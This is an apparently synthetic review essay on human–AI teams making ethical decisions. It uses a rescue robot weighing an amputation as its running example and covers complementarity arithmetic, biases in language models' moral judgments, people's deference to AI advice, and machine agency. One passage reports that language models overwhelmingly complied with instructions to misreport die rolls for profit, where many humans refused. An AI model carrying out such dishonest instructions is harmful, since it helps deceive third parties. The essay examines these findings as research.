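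An ethical decision can involve both finding options and choosing between them. In the rescue case, a responder under pressure might overlook an option. The experiment suggests that AI could help people find options even if it made them worse at choosing, but it tested product ideas, which are very different from decisions about amputation.

### Designing for complementarity

Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, propose a framework for building teams that do better than these averages. It covers reasoning, memory and attention, and the governance that coordinates them. For example, an AI could watch many streams of data for anomalies while people handle ambiguous or unfamiliar cases. Gonzalez and colleagues expect the largest gains in complex, uncertain tasks where people and AI make different errors.

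Gonzalez and colleagues propose dividing ethical authority so that people set the goals and limits and approve consequential decisions, while the AI keeps records and checks that the team follows its own rules. They base this division on the view that an AI has no values of its own and cannot bear responsibility. This is an argument about who may decide, so it would apply even if the AI made better choices. They acknowledge that much of the evidence for complementarity comes from laboratories, small deployments and prototypes. They also take the 2024 meta-analysis to suggest that teams can outperform both the person and the AI working alone when people understand when to rely on the AI. That reading is optimistic, because the average team in the meta-analysis did not outperform both, and giving people explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference.

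*Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) uses "synergy gap" to mean the persistent difference between what human–AI teams achieve and what they could achieve. It attributes the gap partly to designers' focus on explanations, trust and interfaces. It lists six elements designers should consider together: the social and technical context, assumptions about how people decide, the people involved, the AI's capabilities, the interaction, and the evaluation. The list came from a series of workshops, and nobody has yet tested whether teams designed with it perform better.

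Most experiments also measure one decision at a time. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should measure complementarity over a course of work, because each exchange affects how people use the AI later. For example, a robot that stops to report its uncertainty may delay the first rescue of the day but help responders decide when to overrule it in the next ten.

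### When there is no answer key

The formula 68 + 29*q* assumes that someone can say which answers were right. In many ethical decisions nobody can, so the result depends on whose values the evaluator uses.

Suppose the medic and the program disagree only about borderline patients. An evaluator who considers missed emergencies five times as bad as unnecessary evacuations finds that the team settled 70% of the disagreements correctly and scores 88% overall, better than the program's 85%. A second evaluator considers missed emergencies ten times as bad, which reverses the correct answer for every one of these patients. Although the team's decisions are the same, it has now settled only 30% of the disagreements correctly and scores 77%, below both the medic's 85% and the program's 80%.

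Complementarity has its ordinary meaning when it refers to the factual part of such a decision, which is estimating how likely an emergency is. When it refers to the whole decision, it means only that the team did better by a particular standard, and someone has to defend that standard.

Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementarity is a poor gold standard even when the answers are known. It offers little guidance on how a person and an AI should combine their judgments, and nobody can measure it until the answers come in, which is too late to help with the decision. It is also relative, so a medic who is right in 40% of cases and a program that is right in 45% would achieve complementarity by reaching 50% together, despite still being wrong half the time. An improvement on average can hide worse decisions for one group of patients, and a tiny gain counts as much as a large one, however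 much time and effort it takes.

Ferrario and colleagues propose treating complementarity as evidence about a decision process. If a person and an AI have repeatedly done better together than either does alone on a certain task, a patient or regulator who can't check a particular answer has some reason to accept it. This evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient. For example, no team can beat a perfect AI, but a team that always follows one would be reliable. They therefore want other evidence too, such as whether the task is well defined, whether users are trained, whether anyone monitors errors, and who is accountable for them. Their proposal concerns predictions with known answers. A purely moral disagreement has no such track record, so the justification has to come from the other kinds of evidence.

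A team may also be worth having for reasons besides accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as sensible where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where an AI's values differ from people's. Turchi and colleagues want evaluators to ask whether a decision is defensible and traceable, and whether people keep real control or merely approve what the AI recommends. On this view, a casualty is owed a decision from someone who can explain and answer for it, even if a program would be right slightly more often.

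This reply has a drawback, which is measurable in the worked example when the correct answers are known. If the team is right 82% of the time when a medic has the final say, and the program alone would be right 85% of the time, the team will make 30 more wrong decisions per 1,000 casualties. Some casualties might reasonably prefer the program. The medic could avoid the extra errors by approving everything the program recommends, but would then have no independent reason to give a casualty who asked for one.

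## What people and AI systems each contribute to moral judgment

The first premise of the complementarity argument is that people and AI systems make mistakes on different cases. In ethics, the usual reason for believing this is that machines calculate while people supply the values. *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming* describes moral theories as "not yet computable by machines" and concludes that a human has to stay in the loop to arbitrate. The recent evidence, most of which concerns large language models, supports only part of this view.

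### What people bring

People often know things about a situation that nobody has written down. A nurse may know that a patient who refuses treatment usually changes his mind after talking to his daughter.

People and language models also seem to notice different moral features when they have the same information. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 short moral cases to human annotators and several language models, and asked for verdicts and reasons. In cases about whether an excuse was reasonable, the principle people cited most was keeping promises (27% of mentions). The models cited it much less, and harm, respect and justice more. In one case, a driver refuses to pay at a toll booth because the car is stolen. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called the theft irrelevant to the toll,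 while every model called it morally wrong. However, people and models read the same few lines, so the study does not show how much local knowledge adds.

People also contribute standing, the right to decide on behalf of a community. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from one medical ethicist's ratings of four duties to a patient. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so whoever chose the trainer chose whose ethics the program would follow. A community can give a person the authority to settle such disagreements and can later take it away.

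People can also answer for a decision afterwards. In *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) describe a social preference for keeping a human accountable for what an AI decides. Standing and accountability are good reasons to give people a role, but they don't support the first premise, because an official with the right to decide can still make the same mistake as the software.

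### Where people go wrong

One well-known weakness of human moral judgment is omission bias, a preference for harm caused by failing to act over harm caused by acting. Jamison, Yay and Feldman reproduced a classic demonstration of it with 313 participants in *Action and inaction in moral judgments and decisions* (2020). In the rescue case, this bias would favour leaving the trapped person's leg alone even if waiting were more dangerous.

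Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, review evidence that people's judgments also depend on how someone frames a case and whether the harm involves physical contact. People can be partial too. When they blame a member of another group, they pay less attention to whether that member caused or intended the harm.

These weaknesses have led some philosophers to propose an artificial moral advisor, which would apply a person's declared values consistently and without emotion. Liu and colleagues object that people do not have one fixed set of values. Their priorities change with experience, which helps them respond to new situations. A medic who judges two similar cases differently may therefore have learned something in between. In Guzmán and colleagues' war dilemma, most participants never contradicted themselves, which also suggests that people are less erratic than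 critics assume.

### What language models bring

A language model can answer within seconds at any hour. In *Meet your new medical ethicist*, Sokol (2025) considers ChatGPT a credible ethics adviser for doctors partly because it is always available, though he recommends a second opinion from a human on important matters. Software also doesn't tire, which could matter to a responder twenty hours into a shift.

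Models are also good at listing what might matter in a case. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) used dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. When earlier researchers scored models' essays against these lists, the models did poorly. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write lists. On 100 cases, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, while the same models' essays had scored 68% to 72%.

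The models also added points that the philosophers had left out. Across 11 models and another set of 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only a model made and 2,542 that only the philosophers made. But about 59% of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom and framing, such as presenting both sides fairly or admitting uncertainty. For consequences, duties, rights and role obligations alone, the counts were nearly equal, with 1,448 extra points from the models and 1,330 from the philosophers. The philosophers more often raised effects on relationships, careers and institutions.

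The coverage figures may also overstate how well the models reason. A much smaller model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, about as many as the frontier models. Either small models reason about ethics surprisingly well, or the test mostly measures familiarity with what people usually say about dilemmas. Still, a long list of points could help responders who have overlooked an option or a person, even if they discard most of it.

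### Advice that readers rate highly

Several experiments have compared models' moral advice with that of people. The best known, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and equally nuanced.

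Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns. They avoided this problem in their own pilot study, from autumn 2023, by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it could match his style. The raters, who included scholars, clergy, business students and members of the public, found Appiah's and GPT-4's advice about equally useful. When they saw both without knowing who wrote which, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The ethics experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so their preference could be due to chance.

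When comparing moral judgments from people and AI systems, it is sensible to match their writing style. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults who did not know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this result to GPT-4's writing style.

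All these experiments measure how good advice seems to someone who reads only one answer. That reader can't tell whether the model would have given the opposite advice if the question had been worded differently.

### Biases in the models' answers

In 2025, Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared the moral judgments of GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with those of people. Their first study gave the models and 285 Americans 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). In the dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

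The difference was also large in questions about helping others, such as whether to stay in a job you hate that benefits many people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but over 99% of the time when it meant changing nothing.

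In two further studies, with 474 and 491 participants, the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. Such a model might answer "no" both when a responder asks whether to amputate and when the responder asks whether to leave the leg alone. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, rewording the question shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

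Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, re-examined the yes–no bias in ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. When a model answers "no", it may be rejecting the proposal, favouring the word "no", or favouring the position of that option on the page. Huang varied these separately and measured bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means none. With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91, almost entirely because it favoured the word "no" (−0.70) and the option printed last (−0.21). GPT-5.6-Luna seemed nearly unbiased on the ordinary test, but it tended to choose the affirmative option even when the options were labelled A and B (+0.42).

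The biases mattered much less when the models stated their decisions in their own words. Two other models classified these decisions and never disagreed in the 22,471 cases where both found a clear verdict. The decisions correlated closely with the numerical ratings that the models making them gave the options (median correlation 0.87). A team could avoid much of this bias by asking an AI adviser for a written decision instead of a yes or no. Huang did not retest omission bias, so it is unclear whether newer models still favour inaction as strongly.

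Other findings about models' values may depend on how the question is formatted. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) reported that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 mostly matched people's preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare, but applied them more rigidly. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers to moral questions could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

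### How alike the models are

Machidon and colleagues' results suggest that consulting several models would give a team less varied moral advice than it might expect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the same verdict as one another 91% of the time on average, compared with 88% for the human annotators.

The models' reasons were even more alike. For each pair of judges, Machidon and colleagues divided the number of principles both cited by the number at least one cited, so a score of 1 means they cited the same principles. For everyday wrongdoing, the average was 0.69 between two of these models, 0.42 between two people, and 0.35 between a person and a model (including some smaller models). A model's reasons therefore differed from a person's only slightly more than two people's reasons differed. The study used five annotators with similar Central European backgrounds,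 so it probably understates how much people differ.

However, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found systematic differences between companies' models. Compared with a representative US sample, most models gave more weight to the moral concerns that liberals emphasise and less to those that conservatives emphasise. The gap was wider for more capable models.

Letting models discuss a case does not necessarily correct a tendency they share. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested six models on dilemmas about harming one person to benefit others. All six gave answers more accepting of the harm after discussion in pairs or threes than when they answered alone. Groups of people shift in the same direction, though apparently for different reasons.

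### Whether the errors overlap

Language models learn from human writing, and developers then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers, so one would expect the models to make some of the same mistakes as people. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) explain in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns in their training text.

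Some human biases reappear in models. People are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several if they don't have to push the victim themselves, and *A moral Turing test* found the same effect in two versions of GPT-3.5. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 played 500 clinicians. The model recommended a lung cancer operation in 75% of its answers when the researchers gave survival rates, but in only 12% when they gave the equivalent death rates.

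The biases that Cheung and colleagues found may come more from people's ideas of what a good chatbot should say than from training on human text. The researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained only on text did not show strong omission or yes–no biases, and neither did one trained further on data from psychology experiments. The version adjusted for use as a chatbot showed both.

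People and AI models share only some of their biases. People show little yes–no bias, so a responder could catch a model's by rewording the question. Omission bias is more dangerous because both are prone to it. If a responder and an AI adviser both lean towards leaving the leg alone, the responder may take the AI's agreement as confirmation, and combining their answers will not correct the bias.

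These studies compare average tendencies, and none of them measured how often a person and a model got the same case wrong. Researchers could measure this even without knowing the correct answers, by giving people and models several wordings of each dilemma and recording which dilemmas each answered inconsistently. If people and models were inconsistent on different dilemmas, the first premise would have direct support.

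### Whether machines only calculate

The usual division of labour fits a program like MedEthEx, which took its values from a particular person, but it fits current language models less well. These models identify moral considerations without being given a list, and Huang found that each model takes fairly stable positions on dilemmas. Yamin and colleagues showed in a triage study that the models also have their own default priorities.

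A model's values can also change without its team's knowledge. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian (more focused on total benefit) from one version to the next. After a software update, a rescue service's AI adviser could become more likely to recommend amputation.

People can still insist on making the final value judgment, but they would have to justify this by their standing to decide and their accountability for the decision, not by claiming that the machine cannot make one.

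### Good reasoning and good action

A model that writes well about ethics may still act badly. Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for the right reasons). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three difficulties that Haas and colleagues raise about measuring competence. A model may be repeating patterns from its training data instead of reasoning. Moral decisions involve many considerations at once, some of them irrelevant. And the same model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints.

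Most tests do little to resolve this. *Position* (2026), which reviews how researchers evaluate AI moral reasoning, cites a finding that tests of models' justifications do not check whether the reasoning supports the final decision. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that tests rely too heavily on ready-made scenarios that point out the morally important features. A robot in the rubble has to notice for itself that a survivor is conscious and able to refuse, and realise that it does not know whether anyone else is alive. Kilov and colleagues therefore include recognising missing information among their five dimensions of moral competence.

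Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could do well on their task and still fail in a messier setting. They cite a finding that irrelevant emotional details can shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. People can also reason well about a dilemma and then act badly, so a fair comparison would put people and models in the same realistic situation and record what they do.

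### Which differences have support

There is good evidence that language models can quickly produce long lists of relevant considerations, that the form of a question can distort their answers, and that leading models give more similar reasons than people do. There is moderate evidence that people pay more attention to promises and relationships than models do. It is plausible that people contribute local knowledge, but these experiments did not test this because everyone worked from the same written cases. They also did not compare tired people with software.

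The claim that AI is more impartial and consistent than people has weaker support, since an AI's answers can change with the wording of a question and its values differ from the public's. The first premise, that people and AI make mistakes on different cases, is still mostly an assumption in ethics. It is more plausible when a responder knows the building and an AI lists overlooked options than when a person and an AI both read the same summary and advise on whether to amputate.

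## How people respond to an AI's moral advice

The third premise of the complementarity argument is that people follow the better judgment. With an AI adviser, this means taking good advice and resisting bad advice. Following bad advice is called over-reliance, and ignoring good advice is called under-reliance.

How often people follow an AI matters less than whether they follow it more often when it is right. In the earlier example, the medic alone was right in 80% of cases. Only the triage program was right in 17%, and only the medic in 12%. Suppose the medic gives way in a share *g* of the disagreements where the program is right, and a share *b* of those where it is wrong. Then:

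team accuracy (%) = 80 + 17*g* − 12*b*

A medic who gives way to good and bad advice at the same rate, *g* (from 0 to 1), gets an accuracy of (80 + 5*g*)%, which can't exceed the program's 85%. Even a medic who takes 60% of the good advice and 50% of the bad reaches only about 84%, so the casualties would have done slightly better with the program alone.

Researchers rarely have correct answers to check moral advice against, so they usually can't measure *g* and *b*. But they can give people opposite advice on the same question. If people move towards whichever option their adviser recommends, they must sometimes be moving towards the worse one, unless the two options are equally good.

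### Drone missions with a human or AI expert

In the experiment by Tolmeijer and colleagues, 428 members of the public (average age 26) played drone operators in a simulation. Some had to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory but could reach only one location in time. Others had to shoot down a terrorist's drone before it reached a full football stadium, knowing that this could kill people on the ground.

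Participants saw the number of people at each of three locations and the probability of saving (or killing) them, and had 30 seconds to choose. In one rescue, the options were an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87, and a 48% chance of saving 92. The first option is the most likely to succeed, but it saves about 28 people on average, compared with about 44 for each of the other two.

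Each participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI. Both experts acted as advisers for some participants and as deciders for the rest, who could veto their choices. Afterwards the researchers measured capacity trust (whether the expert seemed capable and reliable) and moral trust (whether it seemed to be sincere and have integrity).

Participants had more capacity trust in the AI, by about half a standard deviation, and more moral trust in the human, by about 0.3. Many thought moral trust didn't apply to an AI. An average of about 121 people per moral item chose "does not fit" for the AI, compared with about 45 for the human.

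People were no less willing to follow the AI than the human expert, even though they had less moral trust in it. In the first two decisions, they overrode each expert about half the time, with no significant difference between the two. In the third decision, they overrode the AI 39% of the time and the human 46% of the time. In the fourth, they overrode the AI 38% of the time and the human 43% of the time.

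The researchers also asked participants to rate how morally responsible each party was for the harm, on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants gave the human expert 4.4 on average and the AI 2.6, but they gave the AI's programmer 3.7 and its seller 3.8. They held themselves equally responsible whichever expert they had worked with. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that a person who has little control over an AI's decisions could become a scapegoat when a decision goes wrong.

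Making the expert a decider rather than an adviser had only one effect, a small change in the programmer's share of responsibility. But the two arrangements were very similar, because in both the expert's choice was the default and participants had to select another option to change it. All participants were also told that they were ultimately responsible. So this result is weak evidence about an AI that acts while its human teammate is busy elsewhere.

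The experiment can't show whether people resist bad advice, because the experts never gave any. Half of their recommendations had the highest probability of success and the other half had the best average outcome. Participants also didn't record their own choice before seeing the advice, so some of those who "followed" an expert may already have agreed with it.

### Cadets with a robot adviser

*Robots in the moral loop* describes a study of people who knew their adviser much better. For three months, 62 US military cadets did command-and-control exercises with an assistant that gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. The assistant was a robot with a human-like face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

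The cadets then faced a version of the war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. They first chose without advice. They chose again after their assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which favoured killing the most civilians, and a third time after it recommended minimising civilian deaths.

After the first recommendation, 30 cadets (48%) changed their answers. The rate was almost the same with the robot (20 of 41) as with the human (10 of 21). After the opposite recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed again and six others changed for the first time. All 34 moved towards protecting civilians. Of the 30 who had changed at first, 16 returned to their original answers. Overall, 19 cadets finished more protective of civilians than they started, and one finished less so.

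Deliberately bombing civilians is a war crime, so the cadets had a strong reason to resist the first recommendation. Some did, and others followed it only partly. One cadet took the next-best option because killing only civilians "would make me a monster". Cadets advised by the robot often questioned its moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." As a group, they still changed their answers as often as cadets with a human adviser.

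The study has several limitations. Every cadet received the recommendations in the same order, and the second was closer to most cadets' initial view, so they may have been returning to that view rather than obeying the adviser again. No group answered three times without advice, so nobody knows how many would have changed their minds just because they were asked repeatedly. The dilemma was also hypothetical, and cadets may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

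The groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between the robot and the human, so the matching percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The study also had no cadets who had just met their adviser, so it can't show whether three months together made any difference.

### Sensible, bare and absurd advice

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested the premise more directly. In their first study, 189 people in the UK considered everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell their uncle a laptop for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a philosopher with a PhD.

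The researchers randomly assigned people selfish or altruistic advice. Those who read selfish advice gave answers that were roughly 13 to 15 points more selfish on a 100-point scale. They considered the supposed philosopher more reliable than the AI but were no more likely to follow his advice.

In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma and then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI about other problems. The researchers had instructed one version to give useless advice. When a participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of this version's advice at −33 on average, compared with 38 for the good version.

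AdviceAI then gave everyone a sensible-looking recommendation on the original dilemma. Answers changed by 18.5 points on average, and the chatbot's earlier performance did not significantly affect how far people followed it. This is a bad sign for teams, because an adviser's track record is among the best evidence a medic could use to decide when to follow its advice.

The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for selfish advice. One group read good reasons, another read only a recommendation padded out with a summary of the dilemma, and a third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply. The bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option, and good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than that. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points away from the selfish option.

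Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. The third premise therefore has some support, since people do reject nonsense. But today's language models rarely produce nonsense when asked for moral advice, so their bad advice would probably pass the check. The dilemmas were also low-stakes, and people might examine advice about an amputation more carefully. The researchers suspect, however, that people may be more inclined to defer in complicated medical cases.

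### When the AI contradicts common opinion

Reasons made a large difference in an experiment by Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*. They adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s studies, in which people often gave an obviously wrong answer after hearing a group agree on it. The new experiment had 165 participants, including a control group that answered without any influence, and used 18 moral dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. In 12 of these, the answers participants heard went against common moral opinion.

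One group joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answers. A second group heard a researcher play recordings of a synthetic voice, which they believed was an AI. A third group heard the same kind of voice, but it also gave one or two sentences of justification. Lower scores meant more conformity, and the averages were 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons, and 1.56 with the AI that did not. The difference between the actors and the AI that gave reasons was not significant.

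Participants also wrote down their answers privately. With the actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI without. Venerina and colleagues infer that people went along with the actors only in public, while the AI's reasons changed their minds. But people have little reason to hide their opinion from a machine if they don't fear its disapproval. Matching answers would then show that participants were sincere, but not necessarily that the AI had persuaded them.

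It is unclear why reasons mattered here but not in the laptop dilemma. Perhaps people can easily think of their own reasons for taking an extra $100, so a recommendation is enough, while an AI that gives a shocking answer without explanation may seem faulty. Several participants said in interviews that the AI must be undertrained. However, Landes and colleagues cite an independent experiment with a sacrificial dilemma in which a short justification again made no difference. The conformity experiment had only about 41 people in each group, and the paper describes its main measure in two different ways, so its result needs repeating.

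### Distrust without resistance

People consistently say they distrust moral advice from machines. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, people read identical advice from either a human or an AI. They trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it in future, and said they would blame someone more for following its advice. Even among people who agreed with the advice, those with an AI adviser expected to agree with their adviser less in future than those with a human one did.

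The distrust depends partly on the AI's role. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, found across five studies that people rated an AI above a human when it only enforced rules that others had already agreed on. A company might use such a system to check its suppliers for forced labour. Participants thought a human was more likely to have ulterior motives. This suggests that people would more readily accept a rescue service's AI if it checks whether a survivor has consented than if it decides whether consent is necessary.

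Trust also depends on an AI's manner, even though an adviser can sound warm or competent and still be wrong. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people found a warm chatbot more trustworthy when little was at stake, but saw more moral agency in a competent-sounding one in serious cases.

People can say they distrust an AI adviser and still follow its advice, because a trust rating concerns the adviser in general, while a decision concerns one recommendation, which may look sensible whatever its source. In the drone experiment, people also doubted the AI's morals but not its competence, and the choices looked much like calculations. They may have followed the AI because they thought it was better at arithmetic, even though choosing between a safe rescue and a larger one is also a value judgment.

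People may not notice the influence either. Participants in the laptop study mostly reported that the AI's advice had not affected their answer. The cadets said they were simply following the adviser in no more than 8% of their explanations at either stage. Time pressure might add to the effect but can't fully explain it, because the gap also appeared in studies without a 30-second limit.

A survey showing that medics distrust an AI is therefore weak evidence that they will question its advice. Distrust could do harm without preventing over-reliance if medics rarely consult a useful system but defer to it whenever they do.

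### Handing over the decision

People may also let an AI decide for reasons unrelated to its judgment. In Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, participants saw the results of die rolls in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. When 152 of them reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. The others had to let a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

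| How participants instructed the machine | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Stating what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Choosing example data to train it | about 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The dial let people profit from cheating without telling the machine to cheat. A second study let participants choose whether to delegate and found almost the same pattern.

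Köbis and colleagues also compared how humans and language models responded to written instructions. People did not request significantly more cheating from machines than from other people. But when the instructions called for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, even though complying would have earned them money. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly complied. Newer models may refuse more often.

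Misreporting a die roll for a few cents is very different from making decisions in a rescue, but the dial resembles the weights in the Agent–Deed–Consequence model. A commander who increases the weight on consequences could bring about an amputation without the patient's consent and without ever ordering it. A human medic might refuse to carry it out, and the team loses that safeguard if the machine always complies.

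Delegating can also spare people from explaining themselves. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), participants delegated between 24% and 55% of their decisions to an AI, depending on the game. They had an incentive to do so because they did not have to write a justification for the decisions they delegated. But delegation can have good effects too. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found that it made people more cooperative in a game where a group has to avoid a shared loss.

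### Remedies

A common suggestion is that people should decide before they see the AI's advice. The cadets did this, as did participants in the second and third studies by Landes and colleagues, and many changed their answers anyway. Nobody compared them with people who saw the advice first, so deciding first might still reduce over-reliance without eliminating it. It could also make people cling to their first answer when the AI's is better.

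Recording people's first decisions is useful in any case because it shows how much the advice changed them. A rescue service that kept such records could learn whether its medics change their minds more often after advice that reviewers later judge good. That would give a rough estimate of *g* and *b*, though only by the reviewers' standards.

*Robots in the moral loop* recommends showing competing values together. The cadets heard the case for fewer deaths and the case for protecting civilians one after the other, and most of those who had followed the first recommendation changed their minds again after the second. An adviser could present both cases at once and state what each option would sacrifice. This is sensible given the result, but the study did not test it. Tolmeijer and colleagues similarly propose that in urgent decisions the AI identify which value its recommendation puts first,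 such as saving the largest number of people.

An AI could also give arguments without a verdict. The laptop study indirectly supports this, because a bare recommendation persuaded people about as much as one with good reasons. If people mostly defer to the verdict, removing it should leave them to weigh the arguments themselves. Language models would suit this role, since they are good at listing what matters in a case. But none of these experiments tested arguments without a verdict, and an AI can still steer people through its choice of arguments. The method also takes time that a responder may not have, and it withholds the AI's judgment even when that judgment is better than the responder's.

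The evidence is stronger for making people spell out what they want a machine to do. In the die-roll experiments, about five times as many participants were honest when randomly assigned to give explicit rules as when assigned to use the dial. In a rescue, a responder might have to specify whether the robot may amputate without consent, instead of asking it to save as many people as possible. But nobody can write a rule for every situation in the rubble.

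Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A strongly worded ban on the specific kind of cheating worked best, though it usually did not stop all the cheating. It was also the hardest to use widely, because someone has to anticipate the wrongdoing and write a separate ban for each task.

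## Agency and responsibility

Agency, the first of the five requirements, combines capability with authority. Lyons and colleagues write of acting "when and how the agent desires", which also suggests a will, and people often add moral agency when a decision has ethical stakes. These are four separate ideas:

- Capability is what a machine can do. The rescue robot has the capability to amputate if it can cut through a leg and control the bleeding.
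- Authority is what it may do without asking. Somebody has to grant it, and can grant it for one act and withhold it for another.
- The appearance of will is whether people see the machine as wanting something. Lyons and colleagues think people find it hard to accept a machine as a true teammate if it seems to have no will of its own.
- Moral agency is the standing of someone who can understand right and wrong and has to answer for what they do.

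"Agency" can refer to a machine's capability, its authority, its apparent desires or its responsibility for what it does, and a machine can have some of these without the others. A surgical robot may be able to amputate but have no authority to begin. Paro, the robot seal, can seem to want company although it can do very little. A robot with plenty of capability and authority still can't answer for its acts, because it can't compensate a patient or lose a licence. The word "agency" is most useful for capability and authority, because a commander can decide how much of each to give a machine.

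### Whether a teammate needs agency

Lyons and colleagues argue that it is difficult to be a teammate without the capability or authority to act when necessary. The argument has three steps:

1. A team member must be able to act when the team needs it, and to object when the team is about to make a mistake.
2. A machine that only carries out orders can do neither.
3. Therefore a machine that only carries out orders is not a team member.

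Evidence from human teams supports the first step, but team members have very unequal authority. A student nurse is not allowed to prescribe morphine, but still belongs to the ward team and can point out that a dose looks wrong. Objecting takes hardly any authority, and even a machine that waits for orders can give a warning. So the argument shows that a teammate needs some authority, but not how much or over what. The rescue robot raises that question in three ways.

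Responders cannot authorise a rescue robot to amputate the leg of a conscious person who refuses, because they have no such authority themselves. The case of an unconscious person is harder, because in many countries a doctor may give urgent treatment to a patient who cannot consent, unless the patient refused it beforehand. A rescue service might claim the same exception for its robot. *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming* asks how society would feel about a robot that could amputate without consent. People accept the exception for doctors partly because they trust a trained clinician to judge whether the operation is necessary, and they may not trust a robot to do the same.

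The robot might leave the two survivors and search for more. Here the rescue commander does have the authority to make that decision and can delegate it, for example by telling the robot to search for ten more minutes unless the structure moves. The argument for agency is strongest in this case, because concrete can block radio signals, and the robot can't help anyone while it waits for an order it cannot receive.

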